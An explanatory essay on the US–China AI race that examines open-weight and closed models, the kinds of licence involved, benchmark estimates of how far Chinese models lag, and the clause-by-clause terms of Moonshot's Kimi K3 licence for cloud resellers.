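# Must a Leading AI Developer License Technology From Foreign Rivals? Open and Closed Models in the US–China Race

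## What a licence from a foreign rival means in AI

Since July 2026, large companies have had to sign an agreement with the Beijing company Moonshot AI before reselling its AI model Kimi K3. The obvious resellers are the big American cloud companies, and three of them were in talks with Moonshot by late August, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

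In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied what might follow if companies kept publishing powerful models for anyone to download. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* describes many downloadable American models as more advanced than most of the models other nations kept private, and warns that "countries of concern" could build on them and save the cost of developing their own. Two years later, it is reasonable to ask whether companies in the US, which used to lead, may instead have to get a foreign rival's permission to use its models, and pay for it. The answer depends on what the rival controls and on which of several different permissions "licence" refers to.

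On the American side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google makes the Gemini models and rents out computing power through Google Cloud. Amazon, through Amazon Web Services, rents computers to other businesses and sells them access to many developers' models. Microsoft does the same through Azure. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Azure customers could use K3 through another company, Fireworks AI, by the end of July.

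Among the Chinese companies, Moonshot is a start-up backed by the technology groups Alibaba and Tencent. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025, when it published a capable reasoning model for anyone to download. Alibaba, best known for online shopping, also runs a cloud business and develops the Qwen models, so it competes with Moonshot as well as investing in it. Z.ai makes the GLM models, and the newest, GLM-5.3, was available for download by October 2026 (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

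### Weights and who holds them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, each of which sets how strongly one step of a long calculation influences the next. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare its guess at each next word fragment (a "token") with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the guess. By the end of training, the weights contain what the model has learned. During inference, which comes after training, a computer turns a user's question into numbers, passes them through the finished weights and produces an answer one token at a time.

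The hardest part of developing a model is training it, which takes data, know-how and a great many chips, and can fail. A company that obtains the weights skips this step and needs only some software and enough chips to run the model (inference).

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is between four and five bits per weight. The file would fit on an ordinary hard disk, but it is several times larger than the memory of a single AI chip. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the computing cost. Most businesses will rent it from a cloud company, an arrangement the industry calls "model as a service". The cloud company sells inference or fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data), usually through an API, a programming interface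 that lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers.

A *closed model* stays on computers controlled by its developer or a partner under contract. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their most powerful models this way. Every customer request passes through the provider's system, and the provider can refuse it. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-affiliated groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in cyber operations, and that it could not have done so if the models' weights had been public.

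An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. With the weights and enough chips, a user can run the model, fine-tune it, remove safeguards that the developer trained into it, copy it and keep it indefinitely. None of this requires contact with the developer, as the technology blog Interconnected pointed out when Moonshot published K3. The developer also doesn't learn who is using the model or for what, because it runs on the user's own machines.

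Many developers attach conditions to their open-weight releases, but users can still do things those conditions forbid. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers often have little power to enforce such terms, and stress that nobody can recall weights after release. They give the example of Meta, whose licence for its open-weight models explicitly ruled out military use. The Chinese military allegedly used the models anyway.

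A *fully open-source model* comes with its training data and training code, so a user with enough computing power could rebuild it from scratch and change the recipe. Few well-known models are fully open-source, though journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source". Willison credited Moonshot with consistently using "open weight" for K3. The distinction matters to a company worried about dependence because, with only K3's weights, it can adapt the model as much as it likes but cannot retrace how Moonshot made it. It also has to wait for Moonshot to publish the next model.

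A model can also move from closed to open within weeks. Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service from 16 July 2026 until it published the weights on 27 July. In October it launched a successor, K3.1 Pro, the same way, promising to release the weights within twelve days. Until it publishes a model's weights, Moonshot controls that model as fully as OpenAI controls its closed models, and it could wait longer before releasing the next one.

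### Four kinds of permission

In AI, the word "licence" covers at least four permissions. Different parties grant them, and holding one does not entitle a company to the others.

A *private licence* is permission from the owner of a technology to use it, often for a fee or on conditions. For example, a cloud company signs one with Moonshot before it sells K3 to its own customers. A private licence to weights covers those weights and whatever people derive from them, so a company that independently trains an equally good model owes Moonshot nothing under the licence.

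A patent covers an invention, so a company that developed the same method independently may still need a *patent licence*. Phone makers, for example, pay the Chinese company Huawei for the right to build 5G handsets. Many patents in that industry are standard-essential, meaning that nobody can follow the technical standard without using them. No comparable standard governs how companies build language models, and Moonshot AI's licence for K3 does not mention patents.

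A provider's *terms of service* are the contract a customer accepts when using a model on the provider's computers. The terms might forbid customers to train a competing model on the answers they receive. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which Moonshot denied. The provider's simplest remedy for a breach is to close the account, which works only while the customer needs the account.

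An *export licence* is a government's permission to send a technology to foreign users or let them use it. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, needs one from the Commerce Department to sell its most advanced AI chips to a customer in China. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In July the White House was reportedly considering whether to add Chinese AI developers to the list, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

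One deal may need several of these permissions. An American cloud company that wanted to host a future Chinese model whose weights were not public would need a private licence from the developer. The developer may also need the Chinese government's consent. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice from China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry, required exporters to register before licensing certain AI technologies for use abroad. The US government might still object even if the Chinese government and both companies agreed to the deal.

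### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a leading country's companies could come to depend on a foreign rival's permission runs as follows.

1. A foreign developer has a model that is clearly better or cheaper than any other.
2. The home country cannot soon match it.
3. The developer can withhold the model or enforce conditions on its use.
4. Both governments permit a deal.

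Therefore companies in the home country must negotiate with the developer or go without.

"Home country" means the buyer's country, and the premises apply to any pair of countries. For example, a Chinese company that wanted a closed American model in 2024 was in the buyer's position. All four premises must be true of the same model at the same time. If any of them is false, the buyer does not face the choice described in the conclusion.

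If premise 1 is false, the buyer takes a different model. The words "any other" include other models from the same foreign country, so it is not enough for China as a whole to be ahead. If Moonshot charges too much, a buyer can turn to Z.ai or DeepSeek. In Fortune's July price comparison, a million tokens of output cost $15 from Moonshot's K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, against $50 from Anthropic's Fable. Price decides the choice only between models of similar quality, however, and by October the comparison was less favourable to Moonshot. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the new model cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, above several leading American models but below Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. K3.1 Pro was therefore very near the frontier, the level of the most capable models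 available at a given date, but not clearly better or cheaper than every other model.

If premise 2 is false, the buyer can wait and therefore refuse a high price. What counts as "soon" depends on how long a lead stays valuable, which in AI seems to be months. Within about three months of K3, Moonshot followed it with a model that it sold for a third less per output token. A company that spent those months negotiating over K3 might have ended up with a licence to an outdated model. Much also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or from one country to others. Open-weight releases speed it up because competitors can study and adapt the models they download.

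Premise 3 is easy to satisfy with a closed model, since the developer only has to refuse the customer. An open-weight developer has given up that power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that once a model's weights are released, its creators can no longer revoke access or prevent misuse. His concern was safety, but the developer also cannot take the model back from a competitor, and can rely only on whatever licence conditions a court will enforce.

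Those conditions are easier to enforce against some users than others. A cloud company has to advertise a model to sell it, so the developer will notice, and a large company has assets and a reputation to lose in a lawsuit. A firm that runs the same weights internally is much harder to detect. Premise 3 may therefore hold for resale but fail for internal use of the same model. Where it fails, home companies can use the model without negotiating a licence. The premise could hold more generally if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would push developers in that direction, but the open releases have continued.

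Unlike with the other premises, if premise 4 is false, the home companies do go without, but because a government has decided it rather than because they rejected the developer's terms. No fee they could offer Moonshot would change that. They may also lose only some forms of access. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would cover the deployment of certain restricted models abroad but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An American company could then be unable to run such a model on its own servers but still buy answers from the developer, if it was willing to send its data to a foreign company that could cut it off. The existence of export rules also doesn't mean that the government will refuse a licence. Within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer,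 MiniMax, had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported.

The conclusion requires all four premises to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time. In practice they are not independent, and something that makes one more likely can make another less likely. A developer with a clear lead has more reason to keep its weights to itself, which supports premise 3, but its government also has more reason to keep the model at home, which weakens premise 4. AsiaOne notes that Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, Z.ai and the TikTok owner ByteDance about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including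 some not yet released.

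## Whether leadership goes to the country that builds the next models

How much a company should worry about needing a foreign rival's permission depends partly on how much the best model is worth. On the *frontier view*, the country that builds the most capable models will lead in AI and probably in much else, so a company that refuses a rival's terms falls behind and may never catch up. On the *diffusion view*, countries gain most from using a technology widely, whoever invented it, so a slightly older model may do nearly as well if the company can get one.

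### The frontier view

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper calling for tighter export controls on AI chips, sets out the frontier view at length. It divides the competition between the US and China into four fronts: building the most capable models, using AI at home, selling it abroad, and staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic ranks model capability first because it expects the most capable models to bring the largest geopolitical changes and to drive sales.

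The argument is partly commercial. Better models win more customers, and a developer can use the revenue and investment they bring in to buy chips to train the next model. Anthropic says American developers have a very large advantage over Chinese ones in revenue and financing.

Developers find better training methods by running experiments, and a developer with more chips can run more of them. Developers also use their existing models to help with this work, so a good model helps them build the next one sooner. Anthropic expects this cycle to speed up as models do more of the research, until an advantage in computing power becomes a lasting lead in AI.

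A lead can grow in ability or in time. Suppose the leader's models double in some measure of ability every year, and a follower travels the same path eight months later. The leader's best model is then 2^(8/12), or about 1.6, times as able as the follower's. If research speeds up and ability starts doubling every four months, the leader's best model eventually becomes four times as able as the follower's, though the follower is still eight months behind. For the lag itself to lengthen, the leader needs something the follower will lack when it reaches the same point, such as enough chips. Anthropic wants the government to help lengthen the lag, arguing that with stricter chip controls and measures against distillation the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with the "several months" it estimated in May.

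Anthropic also expects military advantages to come quickly. It says a government that controls a model with a new ability to find software flaws or select targets could deploy that ability within weeks. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

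Anthropic sells frontier models and competes with Chinese developers that charge less. It would profit from policies that left those developers with fewer chips, whether or not the policies also made the US safer.

US government strategy documents aim for American leadership in AI but define it more broadly than building the next models. President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI made it US policy to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, and told agencies to help protect American developers from foreign spying. According to the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan therefore promotes exports of American chips, models and software as well as the development of new models. Governments also want a lead because it brings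 bargaining power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the US and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the US was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

### The diffusion view

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the best-known historical case for the diffusion view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gain most are those that spread "general-purpose technologies", such as electricity or the computer, furthest across their industries. The benefits take decades to arrive because companies have to reorganise their work around these technologies. Ding thinks that spreading them depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians than on having the most brilliant inventors. He was arguing against an older theory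 in which a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting the early profits.

He tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France and other rivals had distinguished scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery, and it mechanised a wider range of industries.

In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, German companies led the world in synthetic dyes and much of the rest of the chemical industry, but the US overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, and the engineering schools that trained people to use them.

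His third case is the computer. Japanese companies overtook American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many observers expected Japan to become the leading economic power. But Japan did not overtake the US, where computers spread faster through businesses and universities trained many more people in computer science.

Three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from everything else that differed between these countries. The US of 1900, for example, also had an enormous home market and abundant raw materials. The German case also shows a limit to how a company can use the theory, because the US could lead the world economy and still need a particular product from a rival. American textile makers depended on German dyes, and they ran short when the First World War cut off supplies.

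The diffusion view doesn't by itself favour China. In a 2023 article, Ding argued that people overrate China's technological power because they look at its inventions, when it is much weaker at spreading new technology through its economy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, uses a similar theory to reach nearly the opposite judgement. Alvin Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, the sort of trade that export controls restrict. He distinguishes four kinds of race:

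- A *simple race* has a finish line and one winner, such as the first developer to reach a certain score on a test.
- In an *arms race*, each side keeps its technology secret and tries to deny it to the other.
- An *innovation race* has many rounds and many winners. Graylin's examples include robotics and clean energy.
- A *platform race* has no end, and success depends on how many people build on a company's products, as software developers do with open models and cloud services.

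Graylin thinks the US is running a simple race and an arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. The difference matters for licensing because a seller's power depends on the type of race. The winner of a simple race or an arms race can withhold the prize. In an innovation race, buyers have several good suppliers. A platform owner gains power more slowly, as customers build their software around its product and find it costly to switch. Open weights weaken that power because another company can run the same model.

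Graylin's strongest evidence is about how hard it is to keep customers. In 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. He also says that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. He cites China's 54 per cent share of the world's industrial robot installations when discussing its ability to put technology to use. That share suggests that Chinese factories adopt new machinery quickly, but it is not evidence that AI has raised productivity faster in China than in the US.

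Graylin disagrees with Anthropic about military use. American forces can need more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and Graylin cites reports that they planned recent operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If those reports are right, having the best model in May may not help the army much that month. Anthropic's claim about speed is more plausible for offensive hacking, which probably requires less certification. But Graylin cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, performed as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tasks.

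The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. Graylin accepts that some export controls serve legitimate security purposes. They disagree mainly about how much worse a slightly older model is and how long it stays worse.

### If AI automates research

The main objection to applying Ding's history to AI is that earlier technologies did not do research. Electricity took decades to transform manufacturing because people had to redesign factories and learn new skills. An AI model that can do a skilled engineer's work could remove some of that delay, because a company short of trained staff could use the model instead. It could also speed up research in other fields. Anthropic expects frontier models to shorten development in semiconductors, biotechnology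 and advanced materials, and so turn a lead in AI into a lead in many technologies. The leading country might then produce several more rounds of inventions before a slower country had adopted the first.

However, a better battery designed by a model still needs a factory to produce it. Hospitals and armies still have to test what they buy, and much scientific research has to wait for physical experiments. Ideas also spread between developers, since Graylin notes that Chinese developers usually publish detailed papers with their models, which American competitors can learn from, and developers in both countries train on other models' outputs. Automated research would therefore strengthen the frontier view most in fields where software can do nearly all the work, especially AI research and hacking. Ding's account of slow and uneven adoption seems more likely to hold in medicine or manufacturing.

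### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed public estimate comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which concluded on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI tested V4 and several American models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

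To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point advantage triples the odds. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. Its 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times out of ten, V4 should succeed about four times out of ten.

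The estimate is based on V4 performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its set in advance and included private tests. Developers can train on public test questions, even by accident, but not on private ones. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one university mathematics contest, but on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

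A single overall score also obscures differences between a model's skills. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but finished 199 points below it overall because it did much worse on hacking, programming and abstract reasoning. A buyer who mainly needed mathematics would have been wrong to treat V4 as eight months out of date.

British estimates are similar or a little smaller. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested hacking ability in July 2026 and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, which require a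 model to plan and carry out many steps. These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between China and the US only because the best open models AISI tested were Chinese.

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking of models at designing web pages and other user interfaces. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a private test of long office projects.

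Within a week, however, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. Those models gained full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, they completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, and K3 completed 17. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from them than these results show. K3 may therefore have been close to the frontier for a bank that wanted spreadsheets but far from it for an intelligence agency.

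### Why months and points disagree

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. In the scores Willison reported on 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two points above GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, and K3.1 Pro fell to 12 points below Opus 5.5 and 11 below Astra. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's newest model came second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In early December, the newest Chinese contender, MiniMax M4, scored 47, the same as K3.1 Pro (IT之家, *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中*, 2026).

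| Model | 23 October, old tests | 27 October, new tests | Mid-November to 5 December, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | not yet released | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 53 | 57 | about 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | 47 |
| MiniMax M4 | not yet released | not yet released | 47 |

The change between 23 and 27 October came from the revised tests, which included more scientific research and harder programming. Private questions or held-out answers now made up 60 per cent of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already begun replacing older tests in September, partly because the best models had nearly reached full marks on one of them and partly to stop developers from gaming the results. The new version probably distinguishes frontier models better. But K3.1 Pro still scored highest on one of its programming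 tests, so giving that test more weight would have produced a smaller gap. The gap then widened from 12 points in October to 18 in December, mostly because of new American models.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had recorded. By late October the same model scored 53, though it had not become worse. Other indexes also weight abilities differently. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the three models tied at 53 on 23 October, score 164 and 166 on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which Lee describes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra on software engineering.

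A lag in months measures how long ago the leading country had a model this good. On a graph of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two countries' lines, and the gap in points is the vertical distance. If the leader improves steadily, the gap in points is roughly the lag multiplied by the leader's monthly gain. An eight-month lag is 4 points when the leader gains half a point a month and 16 points when it gains two. In the spring, V4 was eight months behind by CAISI's estimate and eight points behind GPT-5.5 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), but it is a coincidence that the two numbers match.

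New releases also affect the two measures differently. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the gap in points widened at once. The lag in months did not change that day, because the best Chinese model still matched the same older American one. The lag grows only as time passes without a better Chinese model.

Neither measure covers unreleased models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that outside evaluators could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5 because the company had not made it public. Fable 5 was public, but its published scores partly reflected the work of an older model, to which it handed about 8 per cent of the tasks in the Intelligence Index.

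If the best American model is missing from an index, the published gap in points is too small. Release dates can also understate the gap. Suppose an American developer keeps a finished model to itself for four months, and a Chinese developer releases an equally good one as soon as it is ready. If the releases are eight months apart, the Chinese developer finished twelve months later. A hidden Chinese model would have the opposite effect. A company choosing a supplier can reasonably ignore unreleased models because it cannot buy them, but they matter to a government worried about cyberattacks and to anyone trying to judge whether AI is already speeding up its own development.

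### What a buyer loses by waiting

Suppose now that a foreign developer leads. It releases a new generation of models every six months, and developers in the buyer's country match each one eight months later. The first three generations come out in months 0, 6 and 12, and the home developers match the first two in months 8 and 14.

A buyer that waits until month 8 gets a model as good as generation 1, but by then generation 2 has been on sale for two months. In every six-month cycle, the buyer spends two months two generations behind and four months one generation behind. On average it is 8/6, or about 1.3, generations behind, and waiting longer does not close the gap.

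The cost of waiting depends on how the buyer uses the models. Suppose each generation's improvement is worth $3 million a month to the buyer. Being two generations behind for two months costs $12 million, and being one generation behind for four months costs another $12 million, so waiting costs $24 million every six months. The buyer should pay no more than that for a six-month licence to every new generation.

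A licence to generation 1 alone would be worth $12 million in the first two months, when the buyer's alternative is two generations older, and $18 million over the following six. After month 8 it would be worth nothing, because a home model does the same job. If the two companies took three months to agree on terms, the licence would lose half of its $30 million value before the buyer could use the model.

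For many buyers, the improvement is worth much less than its price. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists the cost per task on the Intelligence Index as $26.54 for Fable 5.2 and $1.74 for M4. A company that already has a model that sorts its invoices well loses nothing by waiting for a better one. A cloud company could lose far more than the example suggests if customers left permanently for a competitor that had the licence. Based on the December scores, though, a Chinese company that wants the most capable American model is more likely to face this choice than an American company that wants a Chinese one.

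The loss could be largest for an AI developer that wanted the foreign model to speed up its own research. Every month without it might also delay the developer's next model and the one after that, so the loss would continue past month 8. But the developer would be asking its rival to help it catch up, and the rival would have good reason to refuse at any price.

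## Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence and the American cloud companies

Until July 2026, an American cloud company could sell access to Moonshot's open-weight models without signing an agreement with Moonshot or paying it. In February, for example, Amazon added Kimi K2.5 and five other Chinese models to Bedrock, its service for renting models from many developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). K3 was the first open-weight Kimi model for which Moonshot required large resellers to sign an agreement with it.

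### How the terms tightened

Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a slightly altered MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell a piece of software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added one condition, which required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, classes these terms as "permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. But in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message to a mailing list on open-source licensing, Stef noted that people were arguing over whether the condition broke the Open Source Definition, the usual test of whether a licence counts as open source.

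The K3 licence of July 2026 keeps the naming rule and adds the compulsory agreement. Willison noticed that Moonshot had also stopped calling the licence "modified MIT". NVIDIA (2026) began offering K3 as a trial service in August but still listed "Modified MIT License" in the model's details. A company that relied on that label could have missed the new requirement.

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. The new model is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence named after the model rather than the MIT licence or a modified version of it. A host with a signed agreement for K3 therefore needs to check whether that agreement also covers K3.1 Pro.

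Interconnected suggests that Moonshot changed its terms because training a model of K3's size is very expensive, and companies that host open weights keep revenue the developer might have earned. But Moonshot has reasons to stay open. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company published the weights of later ones. It also has too few chips to serve everyone, and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. Some customers wouldn't send sensitive data to a Chinese company's computers. So Moonshot needs other companies to host K3, and the licence lets it ask them for money.

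Meta set a much higher threshold for Llama 2 in 2023. Companies had to ask its permission only if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. MiniMax was stricter than Moonshot, barring all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, according to BestHub.

### The K3 licence clause by clause

Moonshot AI's licence gives anyone with a copy of K3 free permission to use, modify, fine-tune and sell it, subject to conditions. It covers the weights and the code and documentation that come with them. The first condition, a routine one, is that users must keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

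The second clause defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to a language model's inference or fine-tuning, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An ordinary API fits this definition because customers write their own prompts and adjust the settings.

Moonshot excludes products for end users in which the model works only inside particular features, such as an accounting program with a button that summarises invoices. It also excludes companies that merely pass requests to a model that someone else hosts. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards customers' requests to various hosts, seems to fall under this second exclusion, though the hosts do not. A general chatbot is harder to classify because its users can type whatever they like but reach the model only through a finished product.

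A company needs a separate agreement if it or any affiliate runs a model-as-a-service business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Revenue from outside AI counts too, so a start-up that earned $1 million a year from hosting models would need an agreement if its parent company sold $50 million of furniture a year. Read literally, "any" 12 months includes past ones, so a company whose revenue passed $20 million and then fell back below it would still need an agreement. Moonshot does not define "affiliate", so it is unclear whether a large minority shareholder's revenue would count.

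Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A commenter on Moonshot AI's download page similarly estimated that the hardware to run K3 costs around $1 million and argued that no company below the threshold could afford it. That goes a little too far, since money from investors isn't revenue. A new start-up with $100 million from investors and no sales could host K3 without an agreement until customers began to pay.

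The third clause is the naming rule, now with "Kimi K3" as the name. Its threshold is also $20 million, but for one product's revenue in a month. That equals $240 million a year, so many fewer companies will reach it.

The fourth clause waives both the agreement and the naming rule for two kinds of use. The first is internal use by a company of any size, as long as it does not give third parties access to the model, its outputs or its "underlying capabilities". The second is use through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner", so a certified host's customers do not have to negotiate with Moonshot themselves.

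In the last clause, Moonshot disclaims all warranties, including any promise that K3 does not infringe someone else's rights. A large cloud company might want more protection, especially as US officials have accused Moonshot of copying from an American model. The cloud company could ask for a warranty in the separate agreement.

The licence sets no fee and does not oblige Moonshot to offer an agreement on reasonable terms, or at all. Moonshot could charge two competing hosts different amounts, or refuse one of them.

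### Developers that sell their own models

Interconnected describes the agreement as something a company needs if it wants to sell K3 as a service, but the licence is broader. Moonshot's definition of a model-as-a-service business refers to language models in general, so it includes companies that sell access only to their own. Google and OpenAI both do this, and both have far more than $20 million in revenue. Unless an exemption applies, such a company needs an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", which includes uses other than resale.

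Google would need an agreement with Moonshot to use K3 to draft replies in Gmail, because it sells access to Gemini elsewhere. An independent email company could add the same feature without an agreement, because a feature inside an email program is not a model as a service. Waymo, the robotaxi company, would also need an agreement to use K3 to answer passengers' questions, because Alphabet is the parent company of both Waymo and Google.

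The exemption for internal use would cover only some of the ways these companies might use K3. OpenAI's staff could compare K3 with their own models or have it sort their email. But if OpenAI shipped code written by K3 to customers, K3's outputs would reach third parties, and OpenAI would need an agreement unless it used K3 through a certified partner.

The licence's text better fits the broader reading, in which the restrictions apply to companies that serve any model, not only K3. It defines "Model as a Service" without mentioning K3, and then refers to K3 separately, as "the Software", when it lists what a company offering such a service may not do. Moonshot may have meant to restrict only companies that serve K3 itself, and a court might accept that reading, but a cautious lawyer at Google would probably assume the broader one applied.

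### Three companies under the licence

Suppose a cloud company sells $100 million of K3 inference in a year and spends $60 million on chips, electricity and staff, leaving a profit of $40 million. If it gives Moonshot 30 per cent of the revenue, the largest share Moonshot has reportedly sought, it pays $30 million and its profit falls by 75 per cent, to $10 million.

The host could try to pass the cost on to customers. To keep as much per token as it would without the agreement, it would have to multiply its price by 1/0.7, an increase of about 43 per cent. For K3's output, that means charging about $21.40 per million tokens instead of $15. But Moonshot sells the same model for $15 and owes no one a share, so many customers would leave.

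When K3's weights came out, OpenRouter listed seven providers, and Willison found that most of them charged the same price as Moonshot. The commenter on the download page blamed the licence for the lack of price competition. A host that owes Moonshot a share has less room to discount, but launch-day prices are weak evidence because hosts had barely had time to compete.

A company that makes accounting software might run K3 on its own servers to answer questions about customers' accounts, in a product that brings in $25 million a month. The company would need no agreement and pay nothing, because it does not sell general access to a model. It would have to display "Kimi K3", because the product earns more than $20 million a month, unless it used a certified host instead of its own servers.

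If the company launched an API that let customers send K3 any prompt, it would be running a model-as-a-service business, with revenue of $300 million a year. It would then need an agreement to use its own copy of K3 for any commercial purpose, including the accounting product that had not needed one before.

The third company is a drug laboratory with $500 million in annual revenue. It downloads K3, spends $2 million a year on computing, and uses the model to search scientific papers and suggest experiments. As long as the results stay inside the laboratory, it owes Moonshot nothing and need not tell Moonshot that it uses K3. Sending a client a report written by K3 would not count as internal use, but the laboratory still wouldn't need an agreement, because neither it nor any affiliate sells access to language models.

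### Why most customers need a host

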